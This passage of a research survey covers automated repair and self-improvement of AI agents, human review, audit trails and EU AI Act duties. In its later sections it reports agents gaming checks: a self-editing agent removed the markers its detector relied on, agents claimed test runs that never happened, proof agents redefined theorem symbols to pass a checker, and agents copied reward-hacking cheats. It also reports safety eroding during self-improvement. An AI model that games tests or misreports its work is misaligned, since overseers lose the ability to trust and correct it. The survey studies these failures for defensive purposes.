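*New in LangSmith Engine* (Saltzgaber and Tannyhill, August 2026) reports that Engine has become more than twice as good at identifying issues since its launch and 25% better at writing fixes, and that it has scanned over 60 million traces and found more than 20,000 issues. These are the company's own claims. The detection result comes from an internal benchmark of 15 synthetic tasks, which test whether Engine finds and groups issues but not whether it fixes them (Bray and Nargolwala, 2026, *IssueBench*). The result for fixes comes from public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. Neither result shows how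 many fixes customers merged or how many of those worked. In August, the company was still planning to have Engine run its fixes against a customer's test cases.

### Repair after a deployment

*How My Agents Self-Heal in Production* (Suresh, 2026) describes a narrower system that LangChain built for its own sales agent. The system looks only for damage done by the latest deployment. If the new version fails to build, a coding agent called Open SWE immediately receives the error log and the latest change. If the build succeeds, the system counts each kind of error for 60 minutes and compares the counts with those from the previous seven days.

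The comparison uses a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing k or more errors in an hour when the usual average is λ:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

The system flags an error if the chance of seeing at least that many occurrences at the usual rate is below 5%. Suppose a timeout usually occurs twice an hour. The chance of five or more in the hour after a deployment is 5.3%, so the system ignores five timeouts, but the chance of six or more is 1.7%, so it flags six. The system also flags any new error that repeats.

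This test will produce false alarms. With 40 kinds of error to check, chance alone could raise up to two flags per deployment on average. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but an outage at an outside service can cause many at once. A triage agent therefore reads the latest change and must connect a specific line to the error before Open SWE may start work. A deployment that changed only tests or documentation is very unlikely to be the cause. Once the agent makes that connection, Open SWE writes a fix and opens a pull request for a person to review.

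Suresh has found the system most useful for quiet bugs, such as wrong default values, and for cases where fixing one bug exposes the next. The system can miss a fault from an earlier version that surfaces late, because the triage agent sees only the latest change. The broken version also stays live until someone approves the fix, so a slow reviewer prolongs the failure. Suresh suggests rolling back immediately when errors are severe and the cause is uncertain.

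### 115 repairs in 30 days

The clothing-rental company airCloset removed the approval step. Its chief technology officer, Tsuji, reports in *Fixed Before Anyone Notices, Stronger After Every Fix* that the company's repair system merged 115 repairs in 30 days, nearly all without human involvement. The system repairs ordinary services, such as data pipelines, rather than agents, and no independent check of the account is known.

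An alert starts an agent that reads the logs and code and writes a fix. A second AI session reviews the fix without seeing the first session's context, and can send it back. After an average of about eleven rounds of review and correction, the system merges and deploys the fix, usually within an hour of the alert. If the same mistake has happened before, the reviewer also requires an automatic rule to block it.

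People hear about a problem when the agent decides that code can't solve it, for example because an access token has expired. This happens several times a month. The system also refers every alert about credentials to a person.

Of the 115 repairs, 54 were for failed deployments, which the company caught before they reached production, and 61 were for errors in running services. One service accounts for 25 of the 61. It may have many different faults, or some repairs may not have lasted, and the number of merged repairs doesn't show which. A new rule also inflated that number by exposing previously hidden errors.

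Tsuji points out that the system can't react to wrong results that produce no error, or to gradual data corruption. Agents often fail in this way, so a similar system for agents would probably need much better detection before it could run without approval.

### A costly defect that scored 95 out of 100

mabl, which sells software-testing tools, uses agents to repair its own test-writing agent. One agent reviews the transcript of each session but has no access to the code. The company reports that this reviewer describes symptoms almost perfectly and gets the cause right 75–80% of the time. An investigating agent therefore checks each explanation against the code before another agent writes a fix.

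In one case, the reviewer reported that the server was failing to delete a step from a test. The investigator found that the deletion had worked, but a later replay had put the step back. A fix based on the reviewer's explanation would have changed how the agent retries deletions and left the real fault in place.

The reviewer also gives each session a quality score. A session with mabl's most expensive defect scored 95 out of 100 because the agent had worked around the defect well. A system that alerted a person only after low scores or failed tasks would have missed the defect. The company now ranks problems by how many sessions they affect and how much work they waste.

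At mabl, a person starts each batch of repairs, settles occasional policy questions and merges the final changes. One overnight run turned 82 sessions into eight proposed fixes. The company says it still needs to measure whether failures become less common after the fixes go live.

### What AI laboratories report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an agent that tries out a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrites its description to prevent the mistakes it made. Later agents using the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time, but the account doesn't report how much more often they succeeded. During the same project, human testers noticed that the research agents preferred low-quality websites to academic papers, a problem the automated evaluations had missed.

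OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that staff used early versions of the model to debug its own training and diagnose test results. Engineers also used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model and to find bugs in how the harness assembled the model's context. This is close to agent maintenance on a large product, but employees chose the problems and directed the work. Neither laboratory's account includes the share of suggested repairs that were wrong.

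### Whether human approval catches bad fixes

Nearly all the evidence on how people review agents' changes comes from ordinary software, where reviewers reject many of them. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that engineers at Meta reviewed 1,285 fixes from a repair agent in early 2025 and accepted 405, or 31.5%.

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene et al., 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google agent that suggests a fix when a developer's change fails its tests. FlowAgent checks that each fix passes the tests before showing it, but in a trial on 195 failures, three experts judged only 67% of the fixes correct. If FlowAgent had merged its fixes automatically, about a third of them could have introduced or left a mistake.

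Reviewers also have limited time. After the trial, FlowAgent posted fixes on 295,508 changes. Developers previewed 22% of the fixes and applied about 10%. They may have ignored good fixes, or they may have finished their own first, since half of them return to a failed change within 27 minutes. To save their time, FlowAgent skips unreliable tests and very large changes, and withdraws a fix if the developer has already edited the code.

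*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in public projects received no review. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones. However, in projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, agents' pull requests went unreviewed slightly less often (29% against 35%), so much of the missing review may reflect the habits of particular projects. When people review AI-generated code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than with human code, according to a study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

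Approval can also become routine. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, which makes that explanation less likely. However, both papers draw on the same collection of pull requests.

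Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, similar to the rate for human code. In 40.1% of cases, though, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Independent review looks more or less common for agent code than for human code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

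Developers also say they are stricter with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These figures are self-reported, and people may become less careful after many reviews.

The clearest evidence of fatigue concerns individual commands, not fixes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent asked 1,053 paid testers, at some point during a session, for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, with a refusal rate of about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The figure may exaggerate the problem, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic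 published the result to support replacing these requests with automatic checks. But in normal use, people approved 97% of permission requests and rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to pay more attention when asked about a whole plan.

A rough calculation shows how much the reviewer's attention matters. Suppose that 67% of proposed fixes are correct, as in Google's trial, and that the reviewer accepts all the correct ones. If the reviewer also rejects half of the wrong fixes, 80% of the accepted fixes will be correct. A reviewer who rejects only 13.6% of the wrong fixes raises the share to 70%, and still delays every repair.

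Asking people to approve everything is therefore a poor use of their time. The invoice agent's maintainer could let a change to the report's layout go live after automatic tests if it is easy to undo. A change to how the agent sends payments should wait for a person's approval, because a rollback won't return the money. That person should also see the diagnosis and its evidence, as far as the system records them, and know who is responsible for the change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who named it for human-written changes.

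## Keeping a record that an auditor can follow

The person who approves a repair sees it once, before it goes live. Months later, after something has gone wrong, somebody else may have to work out what happened. A repair process is *auditable* if an outsider can answer four questions from its records, without relying on anyone's memory:

1. What changed?
2. What evidence supported the change?
3. Who or what approved it?
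4. Which version was running when the harm occurred?

Auditability is different from explainability, which concerns why a model produced a particular output. An auditor can look up who approved a new stopping rule without that explanation. Auditability also requires more than logging, because a company can keep every trace and every version of its code and still be unable to tell which failed run led to which edit.

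### The record of one repair

Suppose, with invented details, that the invoice agent failed to save its report in run 4127, and a repair agent added the rule that no run may end until a file exists. Two weeks later, the rule blocks a user's question about an invoice's due date, which needs no file, and the user pays late. The record of the repair could look like this:

| Item | Entry | What an auditor can't tell without it |
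|---|---|---|
| Trace | Run 4127, with the full text the model received at each step | Whether the failure happened as described |
| Diagnosis | The harness accepted a closing message although no file existed; confidence 80% | Why the repair agent changed the stopping rule |
| Rejected alternatives | Lost instruction: it was in the model's last input. Failed write: the trace has no write command | Whether the repair agent considered other causes |
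| Change | The edited lines, from version 41 to version 42 | What changed |
| Test results | Version 41 forgot the report in 3 of 14 runs, version 42 in none. 30 other tasks passed, and all of them produce a file | Whether the repair worked, and what nobody tested |
| Versions | Harness, prompt and model versions, stored with every run | Which version failed to answer the user |
| Approval | The engineer's name, the time and the exact version approved | Who accepted the change |
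| Undo | Return to version 41 and rerun the blocked tasks | How to restore the old behaviour, and what a rollback leaves unrepaired |

With this record, the auditor can open the run that failed the user, find version 42 in its trace and look up the change. The test results then show that none of the 30 other tasks was a simple question, so those tests did not cover this kind of request.

The version number has to be stored with the run. Deployment dates are a poor substitute, since a copy of the agent that was already running when an update was deployed may still be using the old version. Even a model's name may not be enough, because a provider can change a hosted model without renaming it. The stated confidence is useful only if someone later checks whether diagnoses marked 80% are right about 80% of the time.

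Jarmak recommends storing observations separately from interpretations. In the example, the absence of a write command is an observation, and the claim that the stopping rule caused the failure is an interpretation. If both are in one block of text, a later reader may mistake the repair agent's opinion for something the harness measured. References also need to stay fixed. A fingerprint computed from a file's contents still identifies the right file a month later, when a link to "the current repository" is useless.

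The record should also show that each check ran, since an installed check can do nothing. One of Jarmak's systems was supposed to require a reproducible failure before anyone changed the code. It stopped enforcing this when a program it depended on was missing.

### A common format for traces

An outside auditor has an easier job if different agents record their runs the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI that give common names to events such as model calls and tool calls. Jarmak suggests starting from these and, where the work needs it, adding what they leave out: the agent's state, branches in the run, what the system has saved, and effects on the outside world. The record should identify the owner of each action and link each tool call to the session and reasoning step that authorised it.

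A shared format doesn't connect a change to its approval, so the repair process has to add that link. The format also changes over time. An empty field in an old trace may mean that the event didn't happen, the recorder missed it, or the field didn't exist yet. Jarmak therefore recommends storing the format's version with each trace and marking anything removed for privacy, so nobody mistakes it for something that was never recorded.

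### What automated repair adds to the record

An engineer who fixes a bug by hand may leave only a short note with the change. A repair agent tends to leave a fuller record, because it needs a trace to work from and can easily write down its reasoning. PROBE, which advises an agent on its next attempt, writes diagnoses with fixed fields for the starting evidence, the primary cause, the agent's mistake, the supporting evidence and the confidence. AgentRx's violation log ties each suspected error to a step. If the repair agent submits its edits through version control, that also records the exact change.

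There is little evidence that such records improve investigations. Jarmak cites one organisation where people reviewing failures argued from opinion until the organisation began recording decisions, inputs, retries and outcomes. This is a practitioner's own account, with no comparison group.

### What automated repair takes away

The record can become too long for anyone to read. In 30 days, airCloset's system merged 115 repairs, which averaged about eleven rounds of review each, or nearly 1,300 in all. Barke and colleagues needed at least 20 minutes to annotate one failed run. At that pace, an auditor would need more than 400 hours to read one month of airCloset's reviews. An auditor would have to read a sample instead, plus every change to something sensitive, such as payments.

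Relying on a model to read the traces is risky. In a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues that Jarmak cites, the best model correctly located the problems in only 11% of 148 traces. Newer models probably do better, but in October 2026 the best ones still picked the wrong step in most of Who&When's hand-crafted runs.

A well-organized written diagnosis can still be wrong. PROBE chose the wrong category of cause in about a third of its cases. An agent's account of its own work also needs checking. In the Codex case where the agent described browser tests it never ran, Chen and colleagues found that the user hadn't given it permission to use the necessary tools. The report looked like a successful audit trail, and only comparing it with the permissions and the tool log revealed that the claim was false.

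Summaries can replace the evidence they are based on. Zhao and colleagues warn that details such as the order of events and repeated tool errors are easily lost when a system condenses its records. PROBE itself shortens long outputs and merges repeated messages before it makes a diagnosis. This does no harm as long as the original trace is also kept. Without it, an auditor can't check what the repair agent overlooked. Jarmak's solution is to keep the original record unaltered and store summaries separately, each marked with its source and the version of the program that wrote it.

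Only indirect evidence suggests that engineers lose their knowledge of a system that repairs itself. Jarmak cites a 2025 controlled study by Valerie Chen and colleagues, in which developers' limited understanding of an agent's behaviour held back their use of more automation, even as the agent became more capable. The study didn't follow engineers over time, so it can't show whether their knowledge declined. A team can test for this directly by asking engineers, before they approve a repair, which parts of the system it affects, how to undo it and where the evidence for it is. If they can't answer, an auditor won't learn much from interviewing them later.

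Labels that identify AI-written changes can also disappear. Developers often combine several changes into one or copy a change to another branch, and either step can separate the label from the code. An auditor may then attribute an agent's repair to a person, even if no one has read it.

### Assigning blame by rule

In a simple enough system, a fixed rule can name the agent responsible, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a pipeline of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works from it, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. The pipeline saves all three answers. If the final answer is wrong, the rule works backwards:

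- If the executor's answer was right, the critic is to blame.
- If the executor's answer was wrong but the planner's was right, the executor is to blame.
- If both were wrong, the planner is to blame.

The saved answers also show how often each agent corrects or spoils the work it receives. Claude Sonnet 4 had a repair rate of 10.01% and a harm rate of 0.25% as an executor, compared with 3.04% and 1.90% as a critic. A maintainer could use these figures to decide which role to give each model.

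Barrak also reports that adding traceability and structured handoffs made the pipeline more accurate. With Claude Sonnet 4 in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61.42% to 97.64%. But the handoffs can't explain most of this gain. As the planner, Claude got about 96% of these questions right before any other agent acted, yet it scored only 53.54% when answering them alone. This gap seems more likely to come from a difference in the prompts or in how the program read the answers. On logic questions, the gain was at most 4 points. The traceable pipelines also cost two to three times as much as a single model.

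To apply the rule, a maintainer needs a correct answer to compare with each agent's answer, and seldom has one. A test can check whether the invoice report exists, but there is no answer key listing the right action at every step. Under the rule, the executor and the critic are also never at fault for missing a planner's mistake, even if catching mistakes was their job.

### Signed attributions and the verdict "unresolved"

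For cases that no rule can settle, Jarmak proposed in August 2026 that the record should keep a repair agent's attribution separate from a person's. The agent's version is a proposal, which engineers can use to decide what to investigate first. A named person then accepts it, revises it or declines to decide, and signs the result. The signed attribution states:

- the earliest action that caused the failure
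- what that action changed, and how the error reached later steps
- the evidence, and the other explanations considered
- the reviewer's confidence and identity

Jarmak would require a signature only when the attribution has consequences, such as when it determines a repair, changes a reported result or assigns responsibility to someone. A minor failure can keep its automated label.

If the evidence fits several causes, the reviewer should record the verdict as *unresolved* and name the observation that would have settled it. For example, if the trace of run 4127 had contained only the agents' outputs, the reviewer couldn't have told whether the model ignored the instruction to save the file or never received it. The missing observation would be the model's last input, which the harness should then start recording. Meanwhile, the team could still add a check for the file, which would help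 in either case.

Jarmak argues for human control partly because automated attribution had low accuracy in 2025. Newer models are more accurate, but not by enough to overturn the argument. People may not do much better, since experts also often disagree about the cause of a failure. Jarmak doesn't measure how accurate signed attributions are, and accepts that the procedure doesn't make the judgement objective. But it does let an auditor see who made the judgement and on what evidence.

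A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. Jarmak argues that people should be held responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires the authority to stop a change, access to the evidence, working tools and enough time. An engineer who signs forty repairs in one morning has the authority to stop them but not enough time to review each one.

### What EU law requires

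The EU's AI Act places its main record-keeping duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and education, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The duties therefore cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that adds up invoices.

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", and they must support monitoring after its release. The article lists specific contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention diagnoses, rejected alternatives or rollback plans, so a log could contain everything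 it names and still leave the four questions unanswered. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that where people and AI work together, the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't meet even Article 12's requirements, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight.

The rule on substantial modification matters more for a system that another agent keeps changing. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the process that shows whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. According to the Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment.

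How this applies to agents is still uncertain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists revised system prompts, added tools and new agent scaffolding among the changes that may affect compliance. Repair agents make these kinds of changes. Adjusting the scoring weights in a recruitment tool may also change its risks, even if the code stays the same. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on where to draw the line.

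Adding a rule that makes a recruitment agent save its report would probably not be a substantial modification. Editing its prompt in a way that changes how it treats gaps in employment might well be one, since the change could affect some groups of applicants more than others. A repair agent could make both edits, and both might look like routine fixes.

One way to avoid a new assessment after every significant repair is to plan the changes in advance. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release if the provider has planned and documented the changes beforehand. This exception may not cover a system whose code and prompts are rewritten by a separate agent. But the general definition already excludes planned changes, so a provider could describe in the first assessment what the repair agent may edit, which tests each edit must pass and which limits apply. CERRE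 points out that providers can choose how broadly to define these changes. A broad plan gives the repair agent more freedom, but the provider would have to show that every change within it keeps the system compliant.

Small changes can also add up. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use the score during and after the operation. A planned update improves the first system, but the others now receive scores unlike those they were tested on. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the hospital's overall risk may have changed. A long series of repairs to one agent can cause a similar problem, as HarnessX's gradual decline on GAIA showed. The record should therefore compare the current version with both the version that passed the assessment and the version before the latest repair.

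The duty can also pass to a different company. CERRE explains that under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations. A company that buys a recruitment agent and attaches its own repair agent could become the provider without intending to. It would then need records that show whether it or the seller made each change.

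None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that relies on this exemption while a repair agent keeps editing its system will need a dated copy of the old design and a record of every later change.

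## When the repair agent can change itself

The records described so far cover changes to the maintained agent. But the repair agent has its own prompts, tools and faults, so someone or something has to repair it too. There are three ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Example | What can change the repair method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed repair agent | It adds a file check to the invoice agent | Only its engineers |
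| Repair agent with its own maintainer | A second agent reads its failed repairs and rewrites its diagnosis prompt | The second agent |
| Self-editing repair agent | After several failed repairs, it rewrites its own diagnosis prompt | The repair agent itself |

Most current systems have a fixed repair agent. HarnessFix and Meta-Harness, for example, rewrite another agent's harness but follow a procedure that people wrote. LangSmith Engine goes slightly further, because it changes its own priorities when users dismiss an issue.

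### Who checks the checker

A second agent that maintains the repair agent can also make mistakes. A third agent could check the second, and so on without end. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same regress for improvement. A fixed improver limits how far a system can develop, and adding another improver above it only moves the limit up a level. The paper's solution is to let the improver rewrite itself. That removes the need for more improvers, but something still has to decide whether the rewritten version is better.

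One reply is to make every change pass the same fixed tests, which no agent can edit. It would then matter much less which agent wrote or reviewed the change, and people would have one program to inspect instead of an endless chain of agents.

But that program has to be correct. In an experiment with Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, a fixed checker accepted false ones. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The theorem's text stayed the same, so the checker accepted the proof. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

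A fixed check also sometimes needs repairs, as Buchanan and colleagues' benchmark did. If an agent makes those repairs, the regress starts again, so a person has to take responsibility for the check. Finally, a check that the agent can't change can still depend on evidence that the agent produces, as happened in an early experiment with self-editing agents.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for an agent built on a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced in May 2025, relies on tests instead. It starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

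1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be chosen.
2. **Find an improvement.** A model reads the parent's logs from a benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

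After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20%. Its changes included finer editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The SWE-bench gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the system chose its best agent using the same tasks it was scored on. The model that proposed features also saw the benchmark's private tests, although it was told to suggest general improvements. Still, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, so the improvements were largely useful beyond SWE-bench.

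The archive mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, a bad edit made later progress harder. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

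In another experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a fault. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. The harness added markers to the record of every real tool call, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Agents could score up to 2 points by avoiding imitation and using real tools.

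One variant reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but it had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector found no imitation because there were no markers left to copy, but the fault remained. The new code looked like ordinary tidying and included a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers.

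The detector itself was fixed, and the researchers had hidden its code from the agent. They report that this kind of gaming happened more often when the code was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the agent still controlled the log the detector read. A safer design would record tool calls in a separate program that the agent can't edit.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, but it follows a fixed prompt to look for improvements. This works for programming because getting better at coding also makes an agent better at editing itself, which isn't true of getting better at judging research papers.

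Meta's hyperagents, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in March 2026, make the improvement method editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as before.

The table shows median scores over five runs, on tasks that the agents hadn't seen during the search.

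| System | Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | Writing training goals for a simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, with its fixed prompt adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did at least as well as the version that people had adapted by hand, though their lead over it wasn't statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement there came from learning the format. On coding, hyperagents raised the Polyglot score from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the older system's result.

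The researchers also tested whether the meta agents' improvements carried over to a new task. They had meta agents from the first two tasks improve an agent that graded solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. After 50 rounds, the grading agent's score had risen by 0.620, whereas it hadn't risen with the original meta agent. The useful additions included a program that tracked scores across versions and a memory for lessons from earlier edits.

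That result shows a head start but doesn't establish a lasting advantage. Ordinary hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 after 200 rounds on the grading task, compared with 0.640 for those that started from the transferred versions, and the difference wasn't significant. Gains were also smaller when the starting point was stronger. On the full grading benchmark, an existing hand-designed grader improved from 56.1% to 60.1%.

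Even this system can't change everything about itself. The tests, task data, language model, number of rounds and rule for choosing parents all stay fixed in the main experiments. The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight based on its score *a*, the average score *m* of the three best agents, and its number of working offspring *n*:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Suppose *m* is 0.45. An agent with a score of 0.50 and four offspring gets a weight of 0.12, while one with a score of 0.30 and no offspring gets 0.18. The weaker agent is more likely to be the next parent, so the search doesn't depend on one successful line. In early tests, hyperagents could also edit this rule for choosing parents. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that their rules beat random choice but not the hand-designed rule.

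### Changes that erode safe behaviour

A fixed test protects only what it measures. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens to safety when an agent improves itself for other purposes. They use the term *misevolution* for unintended harm that results, and in September 2025 they reported it in four parts of an agent:

- **Model.** Several models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, and all became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. An agent that trained itself to use a computer lost its earlier caution about phishing sites.
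- **Memory.** A coding agent worked on software issues for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them.
- **Tools.** In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could write a tool for a harmless job and reuse it where security mattered. A tool for unpacking archives, for example, might let a file overwrite part of the operating system. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely.
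- **Workflow.** A search program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding agent to raise its score. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts and picked one, which favoured more detailed answers, including more detailed harmful ones.

The damage could be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

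Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety instruction in the workflow raised them from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still lower than before it trained itself. The researchers recommend scanning new tools for vulnerabilities and checking them again before reuse, but they didn't test this.

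*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models in February 2026. In the memory test, each model received a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

| Model | Sales: no memory | With memory | With a reminder | Service: no memory | With memory | With a reminder |
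|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 60% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In customer service, 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe answers at least 90% of the time once they had the memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any of the four fields tested, so the problem isn't inevitable. But when Claude used tools, 40% of its reuse cases were unsafe, and a reminder made no difference. Kimi K2 gave two more unsafe answers in sales with a reminder than without one. The report includes this among the cases where reminders backfired, but with about ten cases per field, the increase could be chance.

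The memory test also measures how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they would acquire it. Researchers wrote the histories to make a harmful shortcut look successful, and an agent with more varied experience might learn a better approach.

Another experiment in the same report supports this. Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Some rewrote the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one of these rewritten files to four models and tested each against 30 attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions. All four did at least slightly better than with the original file. The weakest model was hijacked in 10 attempts instead of 16. The researchers suggest this happened because many of the forum's posts were about security.

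### Cheating that spreads through accepted work

Agents can also learn from one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Vaid tested whether they copy cheating. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

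Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and an automatic check labelled each one "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the tests would be accepted.

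Rejecting cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. The example may have shown them how to pass a test that honest work couldn't. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Among agents who were warned, 20% copied a cheat with no label and 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

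The habit carried over to a new problem when the same conversation continued. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new session removed most of the effect.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid points out that how the models rank may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

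It is harder to tell whether one agent influenced another in real incidents than in Vaid's experiments, where the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used exploits suggested by others on a message board. The agents that used them would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

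A repair agent that reads a library of accepted fixes is in a similar position to these teammates. If one accepted fix made a failing test pass by special-casing the test's input, later repair agents might copy the method and treat its acceptance as permission. A maintainer could reduce the risk by accepting fixes only after they pass hidden tests, which Vaid recommends, and by removing bad fixes from the library instead of just marking them as rejected, which Vaid suggests studying.

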